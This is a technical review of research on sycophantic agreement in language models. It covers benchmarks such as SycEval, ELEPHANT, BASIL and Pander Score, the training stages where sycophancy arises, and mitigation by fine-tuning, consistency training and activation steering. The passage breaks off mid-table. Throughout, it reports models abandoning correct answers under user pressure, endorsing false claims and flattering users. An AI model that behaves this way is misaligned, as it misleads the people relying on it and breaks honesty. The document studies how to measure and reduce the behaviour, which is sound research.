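# Training and activation-steering methods for reducing sycophantic agreement in language models

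## What sycophantic agreement is and where a model can be changed

Sycophantic agreement is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's view more than the available evidence warrants. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) gives a typical example. A user asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly answered China. The user said this didn't sound right and asked whether the model was sure, but gave no figure, source or argument. The model apologised, cited United Nations food statistics and changed its answer to India, which it repeated when asked for a final answer.

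In ancient Athens, a sycophant was someone who made false accusations for personal gain, and the word "sycophancy" still suggests a motive. Most researchers who apply it to language models mean only a pattern in the output. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that the studies they reviewed never asked people whether the answers seemed fawning, and that some of what these studies measure is hard to distinguish from ordinary personalisation.

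Three kinds of sycophantic agreement recur in the literature. Factual sycophancy means endorsing a user's false claim that the model would reject if asked neutrally. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested it with 2,500 clearly false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of Google's Flan-PaLM models rejected nearly all the sums when the prompt contained no opinion, but the models tended to agree when it introduced the user as a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum. The test needs the neutral question to distinguish sycophancy from poor arithmetic, which would lead a model to get the sum wrong in both cases.

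Feedback sycophancy means judging a piece of work more favourably because the user wrote it or likes it. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again with a sentence added, such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments became more positive or more negative depending on the added sentence, although the work had not changed.

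Social sycophancy is excessive validation of a user's conduct, feelings or framing in open-ended advice. Its main benchmark, ELEPHANT by Cheng and colleagues, draws partly on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. A second model checks whether the tested model's advice validates the writer, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Such questions have no answer key, so the benchmark compares models' advice with advice that people gave.

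### Several behaviours under one name

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours in them by what the model defers to and how openly it does so. The model may defer to the user's position (a checkable claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their traits or emotions), and it may do so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers cover open agreement with checkable claims and only one covers implicit deference to a user's abilities or character, so evidence about remedies is likely to be similarly uneven.

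In a survey by the same authors, 106 researchers rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours counted as sycophantic. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the average over all 106 was very stable. On average, they rated deference to a user's position as sycophantic whether it was open (1.13) or implicit (1.20), but deference to the person as sycophantic when it was open (1.15) and hardly at all when it was implicit (0.14). Experts therefore disagree about whether a model that quietly softens its criticism to spare someone's feelings is sycophantic or just polite.

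The distinction between these behaviours matters because they don't rise and fall together. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that uses arguments against a model's correct answers, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by following three small models through training, all from developers who publish every intermediate version. Each entry below gives the score of the raw pretrained model and then that of the finished assistant, in per cent, where higher is more sycophantic.

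| Model | Abandons correct answers (SycEval) | Agrees with stated opinions | Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

In all three models, training made the assistant better at keeping a correct answer but worse on the other two measures, so reporting only the first result would make the training look successful. The starting values are rough because raw models often produce malformed text, some of which Yang and colleagues had to discard. But the differences are far too large and too consistent to be explained by that.

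There is also some evidence that models represent different kinds of sycophancy separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that steering could strengthen or weaken one behaviour with little effect on the others. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier that saw only the text told them apart 57.8% of the time, whereas the activations separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer on. Perfect separation is limited evidence, because activations typically have thousands of dimensions, and a few hundred examples can often be split cleanly in such a space whatever their labels. The steering result is stronger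 evidence because it changed what the models wrote.

### The stages of training, and the model at run time

Developers build an assistant in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) on a vast amount of text. The result is called a base model. Hardly anyone can afford to repeat pretraining, and nearly all work on reducing sycophancy starts after it.

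**Supervised fine-tuning** continues training a model on curated prompts with good answers, so that it learns to reply as an assistant does. To reduce agreement, developers can add examples in which the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion. This requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. It can take little compute. Wei and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for a model with 8 billion parameters, and six hours on 512 chips for one with 540 billion. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) compares several methods on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 1,600 training examples for the supervised ones. One of those methods tunes only the attention heads (explained below) most responsible for sycophancy. All of the paper's methods use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and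 trains a small set of additional ones. Removing the additional weights restores the original model exactly, whereas undoing ordinary fine-tuning requires a saved copy.

**Preference data and the reward model** come next. People or another model compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a reward model on these judgments to score any response. An intervention here might change who does the comparing, which pairs they see, or how the reward model scores agreement. Gathering new judgments is the main expense, and few people outside the company that trained a commercial assistant can access its reward model. Some changes need no new data. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of every dialogue that Anthropic's reward model scored. Picking the best of several responses with this altered scorer gave less sycophantic results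 than picking with the original. A developer can immediately undo such a change to the scorer, but that doesn't undo what an assistant has already learned from training against it.

**Reinforcement learning** then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score highly. In its usual form the training seeks the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

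where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has drifted from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation, and a model that optimises it without restraint ends up exploiting its errors. For present purposes it cuts both ways. If the reward model slightly favours agreement, the penalty limits how much agreement training can add, but if the starting model already agrees too much, the penalty also holds it there.

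Reinforcement learning usually takes the most compute, since the model has to generate new responses throughout training and each one has to be scored. DPO (direct preference optimisation) avoids this by training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It treats $\beta \ln(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ as the reward and widens the reward gap between the two responses in each pair. This makes preference training feasible for anyone who has the weights and a set of pairs. Either method can be undone by restoring a saved copy of the model or removing a LoRA add-on.

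**Activations at run time** are the last place, and changing them involves no training of the weights. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, carrying along a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it, in two steps:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\mathrm{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Each step also rescales its input, which is omitted here. In the attention step, many attention heads work in parallel, each copying information from earlier tokens to the current one. This is how a user's stated opinion can reach the point where the model produces its answer. The MLP step is a small network that processes each position separately.

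A steering vector is the difference between a model's average residual-stream activations on examples with sycophantic agreement and on examples without it. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of that vector while the model generates text makes the behaviour more frequent if $\alpha$ is positive and less frequent if it is negative. A linear probe uses the same activations only to detect whether sycophancy is present. Yang and colleagues extracted their vectors from 450 pairs of answers, with a single pass through the model for each answer. One could undo the intervention for a single request by setting $\alpha$ to zero. Steering requires running code inside the model, which is possible with open weights or within the developer's own systems, but normally not for a customer who pays for a hosted assistant. A vector added at every position also affects every answer while it is on, including answers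 in which the user is right.

### How much preference training is to blame

The idea that preference training causes sycophancy goes back to two early papers. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models a short biography of a user with stated views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a question related to those views. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, echoed the user more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did not remove this tendency. Wei and colleagues report that it sometimes increased it, while Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, read the same results as no change in either direction. Sharma and colleagues then found sycophancy in all five released assistants they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake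 on 98% of questions when challenged, and a user's wrong suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27% (in LLaMA 2). In 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, though people also favoured truthful responses. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It did so much less often when the correction explained the error, but still in 45% of cases on the hardest misconceptions.

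Sharma and colleagues also noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages had probably contributed. The field seems to have partly overlooked this, as 88.7% of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed agreed that preference learning is the primary cause. But Yang and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning their three models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, on every benchmark. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models for two separate behaviours. Every base model already shifted towards a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger with a record of being wrong. Dropping an answer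 after a bare "Are you sure?" was mostly absent from base models and appeared with later training, in some cases as early as supervised fine-tuning.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). In OLMo 3 7B, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues tested the same two stages of the same model and found a rise from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations, and the model abandoned most answers even before DPO. Blank and colleagues used short challenges to multiple-choice answers, a milder test that probably left more room for an increase.

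Blank and colleagues also offer an explanation that fits both results. In about half of OLMo's preference pairs, the preferred response comes from a large model and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family. The large model gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO passed this tendency on even though none of the pairs shows a model caving in to a user. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs with the labels swapped, the rate of giving way fell to 0.6%, presumably with some loss of quality, since the training now favored the weaker model's responses. Tülu 3's pairs come from a mixed pool of models, with a judge choosing between the responses. All three of the 2026 stage studies found that Tülu 3 became slightly less prone to abandon correct answers at its DPO stage.

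For someone planning an intervention, the make-up of the preference pairs therefore matters more than whether there is a preference stage. The data is also hard to fix by removing bad pairs, because the signal is spread thinly across them. Removing up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000 pairs, chosen with a probe, had little effect. Changing which models write the responses looks more promising. The same concern applies to supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues concede that much of their models' fine-tuning data came from larger commercial systems that had already gone through preference training, so part of what they attribute to supervised fine-tuning may come from the preference training of those systems.

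## Measuring sycophancy separately from accuracy

Two of the studies above got very different results from the same version of OLMo 3 7B, largely because they tested it differently. A team that chooses its test after training can easily choose one that gives the result it hoped for. It is safer to build the test first and run it unchanged on the model before and after the intervention.

### Four versions of each question

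A good test puts each question to the model in four ways: alone, with a wrong opinion from the user, with a right opinion from the user, and with real evidence. Most of this design comes from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. In their test, the model answers the question alone, then answers again after a second message that either pushes a wrong answer or supplies a reference note. They have no condition in which the user is right but gives no evidence. That condition is worth adding because, without it, a model that has learned to contradict every user can look like one that has learned to resist wrong opinions.

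| Condition | User's message | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The question alone | Neutral accuracy |
| Wrong opinion | "I think the answer is [wrong answer]. Are you sure?" | Yielding rate |
| Right opinion | "I think the answer is [right answer]. Are you sure?" | Overcorrection |
| Evidence | "Here is a reference note: [note]" | Updating rate |

Let $C$ be the set of questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally and $W$ the set that it gets wrong. Write $y^*$ for the correct answer and $\hat y_1$ for the model's answer after the second message. Neutral accuracy $A$, yielding rate $Y$ and updating rate $U$ are then

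$$A = \frac{|C|}{|C|+|W|}, \qquad Y = \frac{|\{x \in C : \hat y_1(x;\text{pressure}) \neq y^*\}|}{|C|}, \qquad U = \frac{|\{x \in W : \hat y_1(x;\text{evidence}) = y^*\}|}{|W|}$$

The yielding and updating rates have different denominators, and no question counts towards both. Overcorrection is the share of initially correct answers that the model drops or starts to doubt when the user agrees with them. It has the same form as $Y$, except that the user states the right opinion instead of applying pressure.

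The three rates can vary quite independently. In Ma and colleagues' tests, averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had similar neutral accuracy (50.8% and 52.9%) and fairly similar updating rates (60.7% and 53.7%), but Llama abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and Qwen only 17.1%. A model's results can also differ greatly between datasets, which averages don't show. Gemma-3-4B abandoned 20.0% of its correct answers to numerical problems and 96.4% in a fact-checking dataset.

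In the evidence condition, a model may fail to correct an error because the note is inadequate rather than because the model is stubborn. None of the four models corrected more than about 17% of its errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, while all of them corrected around 60% or more on questions about obscure people and works. Ma and colleagues retrieved the Wikipedia pages used for the TruthfulQA notes, and some of those notes may not settle the question. A simple check is to include the note before the question in the first prompt. If the model still answers incorrectly, its failure to update is weak evidence of stubbornness.

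Ma and colleagues also presented the same note as the user's own claim, beginning with "I think". The average updating rate fell for all four models, with Qwen's falling from 53.7% to 40.0%. So models that give in to a user's unsupported claim can also discount good information because it came from a user, and detecting this requires testing both framings.

### What a falling score can hide

A model's sycophancy score may fall after training because the model has become better at resisting pressure to agree. The score may also fall because the model has learned the answers to the test questions, lost some knowledge, started to hedge, or started to disagree with everyone.

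Learning is the easiest of these to quantify. Take a test of 1,000 questions. Before training, the model answers 600 correctly when asked neutrally and abandons 40% of those under pressure, which leaves 360 correct answers. After training it answers 800 correctly and abandons 25%, which leaves 600. The number of answers held under pressure has risen by 240. If the model had learned 200 new answers and remained as pliable as before, it would have kept 60% of them, or 200 × 0.60 = 120. The other 120 come from resistance, because the model now keeps an extra 15% of its 800 correct answers (800 × 0.15 = 120). In general, writing 0 for before and 1 for after,

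$$A_1(1-Y_1) - A_0(1-Y_0) = \underbrace{(A_1-A_0)(1-Y_0)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{A_1(Y_0-Y_1)}_{\text{resistance}}$$

Only half of the improvement therefore comes from reduced sycophancy, though this split depends on a convention. If we credit resistance only on the original 600 questions, it accounts for 90 answers and knowledge for 150. Both splits are valid, and readers can calculate both if a study reports all four numbers.

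The yielding rate has a subtler problem, because the 40% and the 25% describe different sets of questions. After training, the model abandons 200 of its 800 correct answers. Suppose it still knows all of the original 600. If it abandons only 20 of the 200 newly learned answers, perhaps because training repeated those facts many times, it must abandon 180 of the original 600, or 30%. If it learned the new answers less firmly and abandons 140 of them, it abandons only 60 of the original ones, or 10%. The same overall rate of 25% is therefore compatible with a drop of 10 points or of 30 points on the questions the model knew before training.

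A model's yielding rate can fall because it has forgotten correct answers, even if it is no more resistant to pressure. Suppose the 600 correct answers consist of 400 firm ones, which the model abandons 20% of the time, and 200 shaky ones, which it abandons 80% of the time. The overall yielding rate is 40%. If training makes the model forget 150 of the shaky answers and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 120 out of 450, or about 27%, but the model now gives 330 correct answers under pressure instead of 360.

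Evaluators can address this by comparing how often the model yields before and after training on the questions it answers correctly both times. These tend to be the easier questions, so evaluators should report the full yielding rates as well. This matters in practice because training can change accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained models to resist pressure, changes in neutral accuracy ranged from −8.5 to +7.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset.

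Studies differ on whether a hedged answer counts as yielding. Under the formula above, a model that changes its answer from "Paris" to "it's hard to say" has yielded, because it no longer gives the correct answer. If a study counts only clear endorsements of the user's wrong answer, the same change doesn't count as yielding, and training that makes a model vague will lower the measured rate of yielding. Studies should therefore report hedged answers separately.

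A model that disagrees with everyone has a yielding rate near zero, and it might keep a decent updating rate if the evidence comes as a neutral note. The problem shows when the user is right. The *SWAY* measure (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compares a model's answers when the user leans one way and then the other, and it turns negative in such cases. *SWAY* reports a mildly negative average for Claude Haiku 4.5 on contested yes/no questions, which became more negative when the user claimed to be certain. A study that always treats lower scores as better would count that as progress.

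### Changes of answer that are not errors

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then challenged their answers with rebuttals of four strengths: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. They call a change from a right answer to a wrong one *regressive* sycophancy and a change from wrong to right *progressive* sycophancy. The overall sycophancy rate they report, 58.19% of cases, includes both kinds, and most of the changes were progressive.

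SycEval's figure is a share of all scored replies, not only those that followed a correct answer, so it isn't a yielding rate even without the progressive part. If 15% of all replies are regressive, a model that was right half the time has a yielding rate of 30%, and one that was right 90% of the time has a yielding rate of about 17%. Readers need the neutral accuracy to convert SycEval results for comparison with Ma and colleagues'.

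It is debatable whether progressive change counts as sycophancy. A model that corrects itself after a plain contradiction may have noticed its mistake on a second look, or it may have deferred to a user who happened to be right, and the final answer is the same either way. Yang and colleagues avoided the issue by scoring only regressive change, which makes sense for a yielding rate but doesn't measure whether the model can still accept a correction. Comparison with the right-opinion condition helps distinguish correction from deference, because a model that adopts right and wrong suggestions equally often is following the user, not judging the claim. Sinha (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SycoBench-600* after testing deployed assistants, finding that a model that is willing to update isn't necessarily selective about when it does so.

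A flip count can include justified changes of mind as well as sycophantic ones. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran 55 conversations in which the user produces valid new evidence partway through, so the model ought to change its mind. They scored these conversations with the rules of SYCON Bench, an earlier multi-turn benchmark that counts departures from the model's initial position, and 25 of the 55 were recorded as flips. Training a model to lower that count would partly train it to ignore evidence.

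### Measures that need no answer key

Many of the questions on which agreement does most harm have no agreed answer. BASIL replaces the answer key with the laws of probability. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model how likely an outcome $X$ is, how likely a piece of evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true, and how likely it would be if $X$ were false. By Bayes' rule, these three numbers fix how likely the model should consider $X$ once it has seen the evidence:

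$$P^*(X|E) = \frac{P(E|X)\,P(X)}{P(E|X)\,P(X) + P(E|\neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

They then ask for that last probability directly under three conditions: no opinion in the prompt, an unnamed third party predicting $X$, and the user predicting $X$. They include the third party because an opinion can be legitimate evidence. If someone expects a negotiation to succeed, that is some reason to expect it too, whoever they are. A further shift when the user holds the same opinion is harder to justify.

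As an invented example, suppose a model assigns $X$ a prior probability of 50%, and assigns the evidence a probability of 60% if $X$ is true and 30% if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives $X$ a probability of 67%. The model answers 65% when the prompt contains no opinion, 72% when a third party predicts $X$, and 85% when the user does. BASIL's descriptive measure captures the 13-point increase that comes from the user, rather than a third party, predicting $X$. Its normative measure uses the distance from 67%, which grows from 2 points with no opinion to 18 points with the user's prediction.

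A model can defer to the user and still have a low Bayesian error. For example, a model that reacts too little to evidence might give $X$ a probability of 55% on its own and 66% when the user predicts $X$. The second answer is close to what Bayes' rule requires, but the model reached it by deferring. Atwell and colleagues describe this as being right for the wrong reason, and it means that a falling Bayesian error isn't enough to show that sycophancy has fallen. A low Bayesian error also doesn't show that a model's beliefs are true, since a model can start with absurd beliefs and update them correctly.

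BASIL also depends on asking for a number, which users rarely do. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure deference in ordinary prose. They had two language models write 32 prompts about each of 349 factual claims, with users ranging from sceptical to convinced, and collected replies from 18 models. Two judge models then estimated how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed in the claim. They did this by asking what a speaker with that attitude would pay for a bet worth \$1 if the claim is true. For each claim, Botas and colleagues fit a line

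$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{logit}(v)$$

where $v$ is the user's apparent confidence, $c$ is the confidence in the model's reply, and $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$. The Pander Score is the average slope $\beta$ times 100. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed confidence moves about a fifth as far as the user's. If the user goes from undecided to 90% sure, a model that was at 50% moves to about 61%, and one that was at 5% moves to just under 8%. No test based on flipped answers would pick up either change.

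Screening prompts for evidence matters as much as the formula. Botas and colleagues chose claims about which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, told the prompt writers not to introduce new evidence, and dropped any prompt in which either of two judges found some.

In conversation, the Pander Scores of current flagship models ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted instead of discussing it, the scores ranged from 17 to 70, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered. The models' ranking in conversation was stable across the two prompt writers, but every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's conversational prompts than on the other's. That difference can be nearly as large as the whole range between flagship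 models, so Pander Scores from before and after training are comparable only if the prompts are identical.

A low slope also doesn't indicate whether the model is right. A model that replies to every claim with 50% has a Pander Score of zero, and so does one that is confidently wrong whatever the user thinks. Measuring accuracy requires the intercept $\alpha$ or a separate test.

### The grader

Open-ended answers usually need a second language model to grade them, and the choice of grader can affect the results more than any other factor in the study. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions and statements about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. Two graders scored the replies using a detailed rubric. The topic had only a small effect on the sycophancy score, while the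 tested model had a much larger effect and the grader an especially large one.

Model graders can misjudge answers even when they have an answer key. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval on 400 questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the assistant, and had two models grade the same answers against the reference. After the strongest rebuttals, GPT-4o found a change in correctness in 93 cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40, and they agreed on only 29. The researchers then read 20 of Gemini's cases that their own judge had cleared of sycophancy. In nine, the assistant had properly corrected a wrong answer. In the other eleven, it had kept its original answer, but the wording or format had misled Gemini. Such errors are a particular danger for mitigation studies because fine-tuning nearly always changes a model's style, and a grader misled by phrasing can record that as a change in sycophancy.

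Jain and colleagues had a second judge rescore 5,000 responses, and the two judges' sycophancy scores correlated at 0.95. However, the judges chose the same label for the kind of sycophancy only 74.8% of the time. One judge could also be consistently harsher than the other, because a constant gap between their scores wouldn't affect the correlation. These results suggest that one fixed grader can usually rank two versions of a model by sycophancy, but that absolute scores from different graders are not comparable.

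The rubric needs to be checked as carefully as the grader. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight assistants to put accuracy first, and scored them separately for sycophancy and for ignoring or distorting what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. After the instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4% of the relevant conversations, but its failure rate on the other measure rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A rubric that scores any sympathetic remark as sycophancy would count both changes as improvements. Human readers are an imperfect standard too, since they agreed only moderately with each other on sycophancy (0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

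### A checklist for mitigation studies

- The study gives neutral accuracy, yielding rate and updating rate before and after the intervention, with the number of questions behind each. It also reports what happens when the user is right.

- It compares the same initially correct items, and it's clear how many there are.

- The sample is large enough for the rates, which may rest on far fewer questions than the test contains. With 500 questions and 60% accuracy, a yielding rate of 40% rests on 300 answers and has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. An updating rate of 60% rests on the other 200 and has a margin of nearly 7. Comparing the same items helps. If the model stops yielding on 30 of them and starts yielding on 15, a split that lopsided would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

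- The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Even without any training, Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy scores moved by 3 to 5 points when they reran the same conversations.

- There is a placebo: a copy of the model trained for just as long on data of the same format and length that teaches nothing about user opinions. If the copy yields less too, the cause may be practice with the question format or a general shift in style. A comparison with the untrained model alone can't rule that out.

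- The test includes wordings that the training data did not contain. A model trained to resist "I think the answer is B. Are you sure?" may have learned only to resist that sentence. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and statements that expressed the same claim. *SyPS* (2026) rewrites requests in several ways, including one in which the user pleads for validation, and reports how far each moves the score from a neutral version.

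- Some conversations last longer than one exchange. In Pulipaka and colleagues' five-reply conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

- The researchers chose the training settings, or the strength of a steering vector, on different questions from those they report. Ma and colleagues kept a separate test set for this reason.

- The grader took no part in the training. A model optimised against a grader learns that grader's blind spots, and a second grader, or a person reading a sample of the changed verdicts, is needed to find them.

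## Fine-tuning on examples where the user's opinion does not matter

Wei and colleagues introduced the method of fine-tuning a model on questions where the user's opinion gives no clue to the answer. Later researchers have mostly kept the idea but changed the target answers, the user's behaviour or which weights the training adjusts.

Wei and colleagues started from 17 public datasets of labelled texts. Some mark film reviews as positive or negative, and others record whether two questions mean the same thing or whether a tweet is ironic. A program turns each text and its label into a true or false claim. For a text labelled positive, the true claim is that it is positive and the false claim is that it is not. The program then generates a fictional user with a name, an age, a post at a famous university and a doctorate in linguistics, and randomly sets whether this user agrees with the claim.

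In one example, a 69-year-old Stanford professor called Daniel Acevedo says he disagrees that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The prompt then repeats the claim, with a question about whether the model agrees or disagrees, and the target answer is that it agrees. In another example, a professor with equally good credentials may be right. Because the program draws each user's opinion independently of whether the claim is true, users are right about half the time, and neither following nor contradicting them helps the model predict the target answer.

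Wei and colleagues then took 100,000 of the roughly 1.7 million possible examples and asked each model about the claim alone, without the user's introduction or opinion. They kept only the examples whose claims the model judged correctly, so each model got its own training set. They mixed these examples with ordinary instruction-following data at a ratio of five to one and trained for 1,000 steps.

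A larger share of synthetic examples reduced agreement with opinions further, but removing the instruction data entirely spoiled the results on false sums. Most of the improvement on sums came within the first 500 steps of training. Agreement with opinions fell until about 1,000 steps and then slowly rose, so longer training may be counterproductive.

### What the training changed

On Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, the trained models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. This gain is modest. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 8.8%, about a third of the 26.0% increase that instruction tuning had caused. The models did generalise to some extent, since none of the synthetic examples concerned a matter of opinion. When the test left out the user's biography, their answers were much the same as before training, which suggests that the training changed how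 they responded to the user.

The results on false sums were much stronger. After training, the larger models rejected nearly all of them, whether or not the mathematics professor endorsed them, although the synthetic data contained no mathematics. However, the correct answer in this test is always to disagree, so a model that rejected every sum would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums, because the models could not reliably recognise them even when no user gave an opinion.

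The training seems to have done little harm to general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on a set of harder reasoning tasks changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 percentage points. As a control, Wei and colleagues trained the models for another 1,000 steps on instruction data alone, and scores then changed by between −3.6 and +0.7 points.

### Why the model must already know the answer

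The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum after training. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to tell which claims in its training data were true, since it did little better than chance on them when no opinion was attached. The filter keeps the claims that a model classifies correctly, and guessing would be correct about half the time, so the filter probably kept tens of thousands of claims that this model had classified correctly only by chance.

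An example can teach a model to ignore the user's opinion only if the model can tell whether the claim is true. The model can then learn that the truth predicts the target answer and the user's opinion doesn't. If it can't tell, nothing in the prompt predicts the target, and the model may learn to answer randomly or fall into some fixed habit. This explains why the 8-billion-parameter model failed to improve, but not why it settled on agreeing with the user.

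The filter greatly improved a model with 62 billion parameters, which behaved erratically on the false sums when trained on all the examples but was nearly perfect once Wei and colleagues had removed every claim it misjudged. Anyone using the method should therefore check the model's neutral accuracy on the training claims first, and find easier claims if it is close to chance. Asking about each claim twice, with the answer options swapped the second time, would also help. A model that guesses would be right both times only about a quarter of the time, and one that always picks the first option never would.

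### A repeat on a newer model

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses Wei and colleagues' method as a baseline for its main proposal, a reward based on how a model's answers compare with its own predictions of them. For the baseline, the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true/false questions, each with and without a user pressing a view. The share of questions on which the user's view changed the model's answer, which is their sycophancy score, fell from 24% to 1%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 99% when the user pressed a view, and from 97% to 98% when the user didn't.

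A model that gives the same answer to every question would also have a sycophancy score of zero, and one of the paper's other training runs produced such a model, with an accuracy of about 50%. The 99% accuracy under pressure rules that out here. It also rules out a model that disagrees with every claim, which Wei and colleagues' false sums could not rule out. Neutral accuracy rose by only one point, so new knowledge can explain very little of the 22-point gain under pressure.

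The repeat also suggests that the earlier model came to accept every false sum because it lacked knowledge, not because of its size. SmolLM3-3B is less than half as large, but it could already answer nearly all the questions correctly.

The improvement held on a prompt worded differently from those used in training, with a sycophancy score of 2%. However, the test had only about 100 questions, all from the same collection as the training questions. A model that had learned to ignore everything users say could also produce these three results, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned model would still accept real evidence from users.

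### Whose answers the model should learn

Wei and colleagues took their target answers from dataset labels, which restricts the method to questions with known answers. Consistency training uses the model's own answers as targets. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) started with a clean question $p$, made a biased version $p'$ in which the user prefers a wrong option, and trained the model to respond to $p'$ as it had responded to $p$. They tested two versions of this method.

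The output version, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, first records the original model's response $y$ to the clean question. It then fine-tunes the model to produce the same response to the biased one by minimising

$$L_{\text{output}} = -\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid p', y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response. The activation version uses no responses at all. It pushes the model's residual-stream activations on the biased prompt towards those of the original model on the clean prompt:

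$$L_{\text{activation}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\| h_{\theta}(p')_{t,l} - h_{\theta_0}(p)_{t,l} \right\|^2$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at all positions, training became unstable.

They trained on school science and reasoning questions and tested on MMLU. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on the clean questions.

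| Model | Before training | Output version | Activation version | Answers from an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
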